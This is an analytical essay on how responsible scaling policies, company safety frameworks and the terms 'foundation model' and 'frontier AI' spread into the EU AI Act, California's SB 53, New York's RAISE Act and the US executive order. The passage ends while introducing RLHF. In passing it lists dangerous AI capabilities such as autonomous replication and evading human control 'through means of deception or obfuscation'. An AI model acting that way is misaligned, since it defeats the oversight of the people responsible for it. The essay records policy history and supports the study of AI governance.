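ARC Evals wanted each developer to state in advance which dangerous capabilities its protections could handle, how it would test for them, and when it would stop. For example, if a model could help a would-be terrorist make a bioweapon, the developer would have to block such help very reliably before anyone used the model, even inside the company. It would also have to secure the model against theft before building more like it. Anthropic turned this into tiered "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the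 US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

METR also said it had been consulting several parties, and pointed to Anthropic's post, a speech by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a press release from a California state senator. The senator was presumably Scott Wiener, who outlined an AI safety bill that month and later wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. So the idea may have reached Britain and California directly rather than through a company's policy.

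### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

On 18 December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, under which it would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. ARC Evals and Anthropic may have contributed to the framework by providing an example to follow, and the British and US governments may have contributed by pressing companies for safety commitments.

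In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI recognised other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and linked to ARC Evals' proposal. The link shows that OpenAI knew about the proposal, but this is only a hoop test: influence requires awareness, but awareness doesn't prove influence. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2023) had explained that it was choosing a different name because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without any increase in scale. Since OpenAI explained why it rejected the label, it was probably responding to the idea behind it. OpenAI gave clearer credit in May 2026, when it wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its approach "draws on the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies first introduced by METR".

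OpenAI had other reasons to write a framework. Before the UK AI Safety Summit, the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI described its plans in an update for the summit. OpenAI also presented the framework as a way to meet its July 2023 commitments to the White House, and planned to use lessons from a joint safety board with Microsoft that had reviewed GPT-4.

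Anthropic's influence on OpenAI's 2023 framework is plausible but poorly documented. There is better evidence that Meta influenced the 2025 version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Another footnote says that OpenAI's new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, but the two companies could have reached the same idea separately.

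Google DeepMind came next:

On 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which links "critical capability levels" to security and deployment safeguards. Earlier company frameworks and the British government may have contributed.

Anthropic (2026), a post about the effects of the company's own policy, claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months", but Google DeepMind took eight months. Google DeepMind's document refers to "responsible capability scaling", the British government's name for the practice, and was published four days before a summit in Seoul where Google promised to have such a framework. The summit explains the timing at least as well as Anthropic's example does. The main evidence that Anthropic influenced Google DeepMind is that Anthropic's policy came first.

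### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The two governments contributed by negotiating and publishing the commitments. ARC Evals and the companies that already had frameworks may have contributed the design.

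The commitments closely follow the structure of ARC Evals' proposal, with thresholds, testing, safeguards, a point at which to stop, and accountability. At least three signatories already had policies of this kind, and a British minister had been discussing responsible scaling since 2023. This is good circumstantial evidence that the proposal influenced the commitments. Direct evidence would have to come from the British officials who drafted the text, and a harvester should ask them which documents they used.

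The summit's own effect is easier to see in companies that had no framework. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks or drafts in early February 2025, around the date of the Paris summit. They would be unlikely to finish in the same fortnight for unrelated reasons, so the deadline probably influenced at least the timing. In its report for the summit, OpenAI (2025) described the framework it had already published in 2023 and said a revision was on the way.

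Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. Williams and Freund counted 12 published frameworks, which means at least eight signatories still hadn't kept the promise a year after the deadline. A harvester should therefore record the promise as one outcome and each published framework as a separate one.

### The EU's Code of Practice

On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most capable models can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign its safety chapter must adopt a safety and security framework. Existing company frameworks may have contributed by giving the drafters a working example.

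Anthropic lists the Code among the policies its framework helped to inform, and Williams and Freund call company frameworks a "foundation" for the EU's rules. Neither provides a drafting record or quotes a drafter. Williams and Freund thank Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the Code, for comments. Someone who could substantiate the claim has probably read it, but the acknowledgement doesn't show that he agreed with it.

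The drafters published several versions and took comments from hundreds of organisations. A harvester could compare the drafts to find out when the framework requirement appeared and who had asked for it. The comparison would also test Convergence Analysis's claim that it supplied some of the language.

### The SB 1047 veto and SB 53

California's first attempt at a law failed:

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Meta, Google, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several members of Congress contributed to the veto by campaigning against the bill.

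Both sides should include the veto in their harvests, the bill's supporters as a negative outcome and its opponents as a success. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their cost and size and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. This was not the opponents' main public argument. But less than two weeks earlier, he had told a technology conference that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers, which opponents had been warning about for months. His remark is decent evidence that opponents influenced him, though it doesn't show which ones.

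A year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill:

On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Companies contributed to the law by establishing the practice of publishing such frameworks. An expert group that Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047 contributed by recommending that the state require more transparency.

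The evidence for both contributions is fairly strong because the legislature mentioned both in the law's opening findings. It noted that major developers had already voluntarily adopted such frameworks but that not all of them reported enough, and it endorsed the expert group's principles. The bill's history is further evidence. SB 53 did not require frameworks when Wiener introduced it in January 2025. He added the requirement about three weeks after the expert group published its final report in June.

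However, the legislature departed from the companies' wording. The first version of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, while SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The veto played a part in SB 53, because Newsom announced the expert group on the same day. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047, so at least one opponent helped to design the replacement. SB 53 has no audit or shutdown requirement and doesn't ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Crediting the veto with producing a law would be generous, since without it California would have had a stricter one a year earlier. Opponents could reply that SB 1047 might have been unworkable or struck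 down in court, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

### New York's RAISE Act

In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The act's language came from California, first from SB 1047 and then from SB 53.

New York's legislature passed its version in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version used two of SB 1047's central terms, "safety and security protocol" and "critical harm", so a vetoed Californian bill helped shape legislation in another state. Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the text much closer to SB 53, and she described the result as building on California's law. The shared wording and Hochul's statement both support the link between SB 53 and the final New York law. A harvester who knew only the two signing dates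 would miss the influence of SB 1047.

### Counting the credit

This chain illustrates why claims of contribution can't be added up. The table lists four of its outcomes and who has at least a plausible claim to each.

| Outcome | ARC Evals | Anthropic | Governments | Legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Yes | Made the change | – | – |
| OpenAI's framework, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
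| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If each group published its own harvest, a funder who added them up would count 11 outcomes instead of four. SB 53 would appear four times. Anthropic could claim the law both for setting an example and for endorsing the bill, but the law is still one outcome.

Credit can also be counted more than once along the chain. ARC Evals could list all four outcomes, or more than a dozen if it counted each company's framework separately, although these largely reflect the spread of one idea. The simplest remedy is to record each outcome once, list all its contributors, and describe the chain as a single story.

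Claims at the end of a long chain are also less certain than they look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 95% chance that ARC Evals contributed to Anthropic's policy, an 80% chance that Anthropic's policy contributed to OpenAI's framework, a 70% chance that OpenAI's framework contributed to the Seoul commitments, and a 60% chance that those commitments contributed to SB 53. The chance that influence passed along the whole chain is then only 32%. But ARC Evals may also have influenced California directly. If there is a 40% chance that it did, the chance that it contributed to SB 53 by either route rises to 59%. Both figures treat the links as independent, which they probably aren't. Asking Wiener's staff whom they consulted in 2023 could therefore be more useful than further research on the intermediate links.

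### Commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic loosened

Losses are unusually easy to find in this case because companies publish successive versions of their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists changes going back to 2023. The reasons in the table are the ones the companies gave.

| Date | Earlier commitment | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic would strengthen safeguards if a model could replicate autonomously | Reaching that level leads to more testing and preparation | The ability, as first defined, didn't warrant stronger safeguards |
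| October 2024 | Anthropic would run full tests at least every three months | Extended to six months | Frequent testing left less time for better testing |
| March 2025 | Anthropic would define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | Dropped | Unnecessary complexity |
| April 2025 | OpenAI would track persuasion as a catastrophic risk | Moved to its usage rules and misuse investigations | Persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm |
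| April 2025 | OpenAI's safeguards did not depend on what rivals did | It may lower them if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | The rival would already have raised the risk |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's level 3 security covered most sophisticated insiders | Excluded them all | They don't much affect the risks that level 3 addresses |
| February 2026 | Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable | Would delay only in certain competitive situations | Pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace |
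| July 2026 | Anthropic would show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company |

Anthropic and OpenAI both downgraded autonomous replication, ARC Evals' speciality. Anthropic did so in October 2024, and in April 2025 OpenAI moved it from its tracked risks to a list of research topics. Anthropic had particularly thanked ARC Evals for its help with testing autonomy, so the most specific part of ARC Evals' contribution was also among the first to be weakened.

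Press accounts can overstate how much a company has loosened a commitment. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions. But the 2023 limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a very capable model if its safeguards were good enough. The new provision letting OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to rivals' behaviour is a better candidate for a negative outcome, though OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

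A harvester could record the change on persuasion like this:

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. It said that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's own "critical" level had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which would be severe by most definitions. The removal of persuasion was also partly temporary, since OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks in the EU's Code. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, so the Code is very likely why the topic came back. But OpenAI set no risk levels for manipulation,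 called its approach exploratory, and said that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Anthropic's change in 2026 was more important:

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to keep its models' risks at acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. It turned its more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said that competition, unclear evidence about risk and a political climate hostile to regulation contributed to the change.

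Anthropic still says it will delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its main competitors have strong safety measures and it doesn't. In April 2026, it added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances (Anthropic, 2026), which is much weaker than a promise to do so.

How much Anthropic gave up in 2026 is debatable. Its first policy let it loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency. According to Williams and Freund, the second version, in October 2024, broadened this to cover a rival that was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Part of the loss therefore dates from 2024. ARC Evals' proposal had also suggested an exception for dangerous rivals, provided the developer openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. But Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding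 and failed to correct it. Holden Karnofsky helped ARC Evals frame its proposal and led the 2026 rewrite, so a harvester should interview him about both.

Reversals may spread from company to company just as frameworks did. OpenAI introduced its allowance for rivals six months after Anthropic broadened its own. OpenAI did not credit Anthropic, so the only evidence of influence is the timing. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

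Under its rewritten framework, Anthropic now also publishes regular risk reports that cover some models used only inside the company, and Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite lowered none of its existing safeguards. Opinions of OpenAI's 2025 version were also mixed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, praises its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

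### Whether frameworks lead to binding rules or delay them

People who accept the dates above still disagree about the chain's significance. ARC Evals hoped that voluntary frameworks would give everyone practice before governments imposed rules, and that companies would produce experienced people for regulators to hire. Critics feared that governments would accept self-regulation and do nothing more. The dispute began immediately, and elifland's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), a topic page on the forum LessWrong, lists posts titled "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". Evan Hubinger, who wrote the favourable post, works at Anthropic.

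The critics achieved one small, well-documented outcome. On 26 October 2023, ARC Evals edited its proposal to say that it did not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation. It explained in a footnote that readers' feedback had prompted the change.

Later events partly support the optimists, since three governments now require or encourage frameworks, and California's legislature cited the voluntary ones as a reason to act. But SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework should contain, and even weaken it, as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic claims credit for these laws but acknowledges in the same post that safety has made little progress with the US federal government.

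Critics who say that frameworks delayed regulation would need evidence that lawmakers held back because of them. Company lobbying over SB 1047 doesn't show this. OpenAI, which had a framework, opposed the bill, but so did Meta, which had not yet published one. Anthropic had a framework and eventually told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The claim of delay is therefore unproven. The complaint that the resulting laws require little is much easier to defend.

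The laws may also bind companies less than the chain suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a legal compliance document separate from their voluntary framework. OpenAI has designated its governance framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as the one that SB 53 requires, so if it weakened the Preparedness Framework again, it might not have to justify the change under that law. The governance framework uses SB 53's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which means wording now also passes from statutes into company policies.

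### Whether frameworks changed any decisions

Most of the outcomes in this chain are documents. The best evidence of a changed decision is Anthropic's introduction of its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says it built filters to meet its own standard. They check what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders can test whether the filters work, but only Anthropic says that the policy caused them, and fear of scandal or future liability might have led it to build the same filters. The engineers who built them could say whether they had planned the filters anyway and what other work they postponed.

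The lapses are also some evidence that Anthropic paid attention to its policy. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. A company that ignored its policy would probably not have noticed a three-day delay. But Anthropic responded to the late tests partly by giving itself more time.

OpenAI, again by its own account, has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, which would have triggered stronger safeguards. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is also partly a matter of judgement. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could have forced very costly safeguards or a pause.

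None of these documents describes a company cancelling a launch or stopping a training run because of its framework. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. A harvester could look for smaller effects by asking for dated launch plans and minutes of meetings at which staff invoked the framework. A two-week release delay while engineers fixed a safeguard would be better evidence than another published policy.

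## How the terms "foundation model" and "frontier AI" entered policy

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a "frontier model", which it defines as an especially large kind of "foundation model". Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021. Researchers at think tanks, universities and AI companies helped spread the term "frontier AI" in 2023. An organisation that employs such researchers might want to count each adoption of its terms as an outcome.

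Terms are convenient to trace because legislatures and agencies publish dated texts that anyone can search. But a lawmaker may easily pick up a researcher's term second-hand, without having read the research. This is another worked example from public records, and no one has carried out the harvest.

### A procedure for tracing a term

A new term in a law or an agency's policy can count as an outcome because somebody has changed the policy. To find out who contributed, a harvester could take six steps:

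1. Write down the exact term and definition, from every version of the research.
2. Find the earliest uses by anyone, including companies.
3. List the policy documents that use the term by date, and set aside any that came before the research.
4. Compare successive drafts to see when the wording appeared, changed or vanished.
5. Look for citations of the research and for contact between its authors and the drafters.
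6. Search for another source of the same wording.

People who want the credit have little reason to take the last step, so the harvester should do it themselves. Long or unusual phrases are the most useful to search for, because two drafters could easily both write a common phrase like "a wide range of tasks" independently.

### From Stanford to the European Parliament

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defined a foundation model as a model that is trained on broad data, generally "using self-supervision at scale", and can be adapted to many downstream tasks. In self-supervision, the training task comes from the data itself, such as predicting a hidden word in a sentence. The paper's examples were BERT and GPT-3, which process text, and CLIP, which matches images with text.

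The Stanford researchers who coined "foundation model" chose the name partly for people outside machine learning. They thought "language model" was too narrow, and they rejected "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting. They also wanted "foundation" to suggest that a badly built model endangers whatever is built on it.

A harvester could write the first outcome like this:

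On 14 June 2023, in Strasbourg, the European Parliament adopted amendments to the AI Act that defined "foundation model" and gave providers of these models specific duties. Stanford researchers contributed by coining the term in August 2021 and publishing a definition that the Parliament adapted.

The Parliament defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output, and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the same wording from the May 2023 committee text, so the harvester should look at the committee's drafts rather than the June vote.

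The Parliament's wording is closer to Stanford's than it first appears. In the current version of the Stanford paper, "at scale" describes the self-supervision. But *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) also quotes a version in which the models are "trained on broad data at scale", the same wording as the Parliament's text. A harvester who checked only the current version would miss this match.

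The Parliament's wording very likely came from Stanford's, since both use the same name and phrase, but the route is unclear. Members might have found the definition in the paper, or received it from an adviser, a company or a campaign group. The British government had also started using the term that spring, when it set up a Foundation Model Taskforce. The advisers who drafted the committee text could probably explain where the wording came from in one conversation.

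The Stanford paper is much less likely to have caused the Parliament to regulate these models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and lawmakers had to fit a product with many uses into a bill organised around each system's intended purpose. By December 2022, the Council had already written rules for a "general purpose AI system" into its own version of the bill. Without the paper, the Parliament would probably have regulated much the same technology under another name.

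Governments that accepted the Stanford term "foundation model" still disagreed about policy. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy reportedly circulated a joint paper arguing for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models, according to Cooley's *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), while Spain and others wanted stricter rules.

### Whether the idea survived the loss of the word

The final AI Act has rules for "general-purpose AI models" instead. The new name looks like a compromise between the Council's adjective and the Parliament's decision to regulate models as well as finished systems. It is very close to a name that Bommasani and colleagues had considered and rejected. The Parliament had already been using the terms loosely. Its official summary of the June 2023 amendments, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, puts the rules for such models under the heading "Obligations for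 general purpose AI".

The next table compares the definitions. The wording of the final Act comes from *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The American texts are in Lenhart, Adams and colleagues' *Lineage Entries*, a collection of essays on legal definitions of AI.

| Text | Training | Generality | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2021 | Broad data, generally with self-supervision at scale | Not a separate condition | Adaptable to many downstream tasks |
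| European Parliament, June 2023 | Broad data at scale | "Designed for generality of output" | Adaptable to many "distinctive tasks" |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Broad data, generally with self-supervision; at least tens of billions of parameters | Applicable in many contexts | Could do, or easily be modified to do, dangerous tasks well |
| Final AI Act, 2024 | May include "self-supervision at scale" | Significant generality; performs many distinct tasks competently | Can be built into downstream systems |
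| SB 53, 2025 | A broad data set | "Designed for generality of output" | Adaptable to many "distinctive tasks" |

Several commentators think only the name changed. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* treats the final definition as a new label for foundation models, and Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* equates the two. This is mostly right. The final Act even contains the phrase "self-supervision at scale", which is in Stanford's definition but not in the Parliament's, so someone in the final negotiations probably went back to the Stanford wording or to a text based on it.

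However, the Act's final definition no longer mentions adaptation, which was Stanford's reason for choosing the name "foundation model". It is based on what a model can already do competently. Adaptation moved to the Act's explanatory notes, where ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* says that developers may fine-tune these models into new ones.

The category also shrank in practice. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines with an indicative test, which Lenhart and colleagues reproduce. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations, would pass. BERT and CLIP took far fewer and weren't built to generate text or images, so two of Stanford's three original examples of a foundation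 model would probably fall outside the category that replaced it.

California's SB 53 uses the phrases "generality of output" and "distinctive tasks" from the European Parliament's abandoned definition of "foundation model". Neither phrase appears in Stanford's definition or the final AI Act. Miranda Bogen, a contributor to Lenhart and colleagues' collection, traces SB 53's definition to Stanford and thinks the EU debate probably influenced the revisions. The shared phrases support a stronger conclusion, that California's drafters worked from the Parliament's 2023 text or from something that copied it. If the Stanford team used outcome harvesting to trace its own influence and looked only at the final AI Act, it would conclude that lawmakers had rejected its term and would miss that California put it into law a year later.

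### Who was using "frontier AI" first

In a July 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues wrote of "what we term 'frontier AI'", meaning highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They avoided "general-purpose AI" because the term already had a meaning in the EU's draft law, so in this case legislation influenced the researchers' vocabulary.

The term "frontier" was applied to AI before "Frontier AI Regulation" was published in July 2023. In March of that year, Anthropic had written about the need for safety research on "frontier" AI systems. Company staff also helped write the paper. Of its 24 authors, four listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at Microsoft, and one worked at the research arm of Cohere, another AI developer. Later that July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called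 the Frontier Model Forum. It is therefore hard to argue that researchers supplied the term and companies then adopted it.

The British government adopted the term a few months later:

By the end of October 2023, the UK government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 1 and 2 November, it held a summit on the safety of frontier AI at Bletchley Park. AI companies may have contributed to this change in wording by using and defining the term "frontier AI", and Anderljung and colleagues may have contributed by arguing that frontier models needed regulation.

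Two UK government documents confirm the change. The taskforce's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), uses the new name, and the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the meeting as a step towards the safe development of frontier AI.

The definition of "frontier AI" is better evidence of where the government got the term than the name is. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and are at least as capable as the best models of the day. It left out the dangerous-capabilities criterion that was central to Anderljung and colleagues' definition. The Frontier Model Forum's definition from July is much closer. It covered models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, and it used the same phrase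 about a wide variety of tasks. The government therefore probably took its definition from the companies, or from a source that both had used.

There is still some evidence that the name came from the researchers. Some of the paper's authors would have preferred to define frontier AI by how advanced it was rather than how dangerous, and the British government adopted roughly that definition. GovAI says in its 2023 annual report that it wrote memos for British policymakers and seconded staff to the department responsible for AI. Sara Hooker, another of the paper's authors, was on the panel that reviewed the government's discussion paper. This explanation passes a hoop test, because the authors' circle was in contact with the government, but the evidence doesn't show who suggested the name. GovAI makes the more careful claim that few others had argued for regulating frontier AI as early or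 as thoroughly as the paper did, and that experts cited the paper in testimony to both houses of Congress.

The older term, "foundation model", also remained in British documents. According to the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), frontier AI at the time consisted mainly of foundation models.

### The executive order's borrowed phrases

The best textual evidence of the influence of Anderljung and colleagues' paper is the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. The definition doesn't contain the word "frontier", but it is based partly on three dangerous abilities, each of which has a counterpart in the paper.

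| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| A "non-expert" could design and synthesise biological or chemical weapons | "Non-experts" could more easily design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Offensive cyber capabilities; a footnote mentions "automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | Offensive cyber operations "through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
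| Evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation" | Evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation" |

Before crediting the paper, a harvester should look for other possible sources. An obvious one is the July 2023 commitments, in which the White House had already asked companies to test whether models make it easier to design, acquire or use weapons, and whether they help people discover and exploit software vulnerabilities. The order's drafters could have taken those two items from that document.

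The third phrase is harder to explain as coincidence. "Through means of deception" is slightly awkward English, and two drafters are unlikely to have independently paired it with "obfuscation" and human control. The order's drafters most likely used the paper, a text based on it, or notes from someone who had contributed to both the paper and the order. They also made their own choices, leaving out highly persuasive disinformation, one of the four items on the paper's list.

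Anderljung and colleagues suggested, as an example, that a regulator could cover any foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Biden administration chose the same threshold for the order's reporting requirement. This is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who wanted a round number just above the largest models of 2023 had only one or two powers of ten to choose from. The EU chose 10²⁵ as its threshold.

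By the time state law combined the term "frontier" with a compute threshold, both had several possible sources. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its drafters could have taken the threshold from the executive order or from the vetoed SB 1047. The definition leaves out dangerous capabilities, although the law is about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois now also regulate frontier developers, and by 2025 their legislators could have learned the term from many sources.

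### Objections to the vocabulary

A harvester should also ask whether adopting these terms did harm. Ranjit Singh, another contributor to Lenhart and colleagues' collection, reports that groups concerned with rights, labour and digital justice criticised the executive order for basing its most concrete category of model on national security. They thought this left surveillance, discrimination and effects on workers to weaker parts of the system, and feared that the definition would crowd out discussion of everyday harms.

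The definition does have this focus, but other sections of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and employment. To record the crowding out as a negative outcome, a harvester would need evidence that officials or funders moved time or money away from those problems. The harvester could start with the number of staff assigned to each part of the order.

Another objection is that talk of frontier AI serves the largest developers. Anderljung and colleagues warned that company expertise could bias the rules towards industry, and that licensing might concentrate power in the licensed companies. According to Singh, US companies found the executive order's definition manageable because they were already doing much of the testing it implied.

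However, a high threshold means that only the largest developers have to comply. OpenAI and several industry groups opposed SB 53's obligations, which suggests that the term isn't simply to their advantage. Whether it helps large companies seems to depend mainly on the rule attached to it. A licence requirement could keep smaller rivals out, but those rivals would be exempt from a duty to publish a safety framework if it applied only to companies above a certain size.

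### When two texts merely agree

The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, wrote model legislation on advanced AI and had to decide which government department should run a proposed new office. Its staff considered the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. They learned from people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of Commerce, that the institute didn't want to enforce safety rules. They concluded that Commerce would need to create a new regulatory office. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same solution.

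The person at the Center who described this episode claimed only that the two proposals matched, and told the story to show that drafting a real bill forces researchers to settle practical questions. That point about preparation would hold even if nobody in Senator Romney's office had read the Center's bill. A harvest could easily record the episode as "Senator Romney adopted the Center's proposal", which this account doesn't support.

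The match is also unsurprising, since Romney's staff would have agreed with the Center a third of the time if they had picked one of the three departments at random. The agreement can therefore raise the odds of influence at most threefold, and by less if Commerce was the obvious choice. It probably was, because the government's standards experts already worked there. To show influence, a harvester would need sentences that appear in both bills, a record of a meeting, or an account from one of Romney's staff.

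### A scale for textual evidence

The evidence for the two terms can be ranked roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A shared word | "Frontier" in the paper and in the British taskforce's name | The term was in circulation |
| A shared definition | "Distinctive tasks" in the Parliament's text and in SB 53 | One text drew on the other, or both had a common source |
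| A citation | Experts cited Anderljung and colleagues before Congress | The person citing the work knew of it |
| A drafter's testimony | None found for either term | The drafter used the work, and may be able to explain why |

The ranking has exceptions. An official can add a citation after making a decision, to make the decision look well researched. A rare phrase, such as the executive order's "means of deception or obfuscation", is better evidence than such a citation. Drafters can also misremember or give a friend too much credit, so their testimony is most convincing when a dated draft supports it.

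Laws rarely cite research, so the lack of a citation in the AI Act is weak evidence against the Stanford team's influence. A missing citation would be stronger evidence in a background paper or a committee report, where citations are normal.

### When a new word changes what an institution does

Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), the handbook that contains Lenhart and colleagues' essays, advises policymakers to treat a definition as a legal tool that can affect who falls under a law and which authority enforces it. A harvester could therefore test a change in terminology by asking whether anyone's duties, budget or powers would be different if the old term were restored.

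The Parliament's amendments pass this test because the new category gave duties to whoever built the underlying model, whatever its eventual use. Those duties remained when the category was renamed "general-purpose AI model". "Frontier" isn't the AI Act's term either, but the Act has extra rules for models with "systemic risk". The European Commission explains that these risks come from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact, so European regulators can oversee something very like frontier AI.

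Renaming the British taskforce changed much less, on the public evidence. According to *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a new AI Safety Institute that would evaluate new types of AI. The institute changed what the government does, but the taskforce already had £100 million and might have grown into an institute under its old name. To connect the institute to the renaming, a harvester would need work plans from before and after the renaming that show officials dropping some projects because they weren't about frontier models.

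Definitions can also remain in use after the duties attached to them end. President Trump revoked the executive order, which removed the basis for its reporting requirement, but Singh notes that the idea of a dual-use foundation model persisted in Commerce Department proposals and federal guidance. A harvester counting documents would see continued influence after the order had stopped requiring companies to report anything.

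A term can also stay the same while its definition changes. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definition of "frontier model" every year and recommend changes to the legislature. If legislators raised the definition's threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁷, some companies might no longer have to publish a safety framework.

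## How training on human feedback spread beyond its safety purpose

Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, and some people who worry about AI now think this did more harm than good. The case, another worked example from public records, is a good test of outcome harvesting because Wilson-Grau and Britt present the method as a way to find unplanned results, including bad ones.

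### How the training works

A language model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it towards answers that people like. People compare several of the model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each output a score. The developer then trains the main model to produce high-scoring outputs. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers output A to output B is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, people should choose it about 73% of the time. The reward model, rather than a person, scores the outputs during most of the training, so the developer needs far fewer human judgements.

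### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Earlier researchers had trained software on human ratings, but only on simpler tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the approach practical for large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. With 15 minutes to five hours of this feedback, the software learned most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

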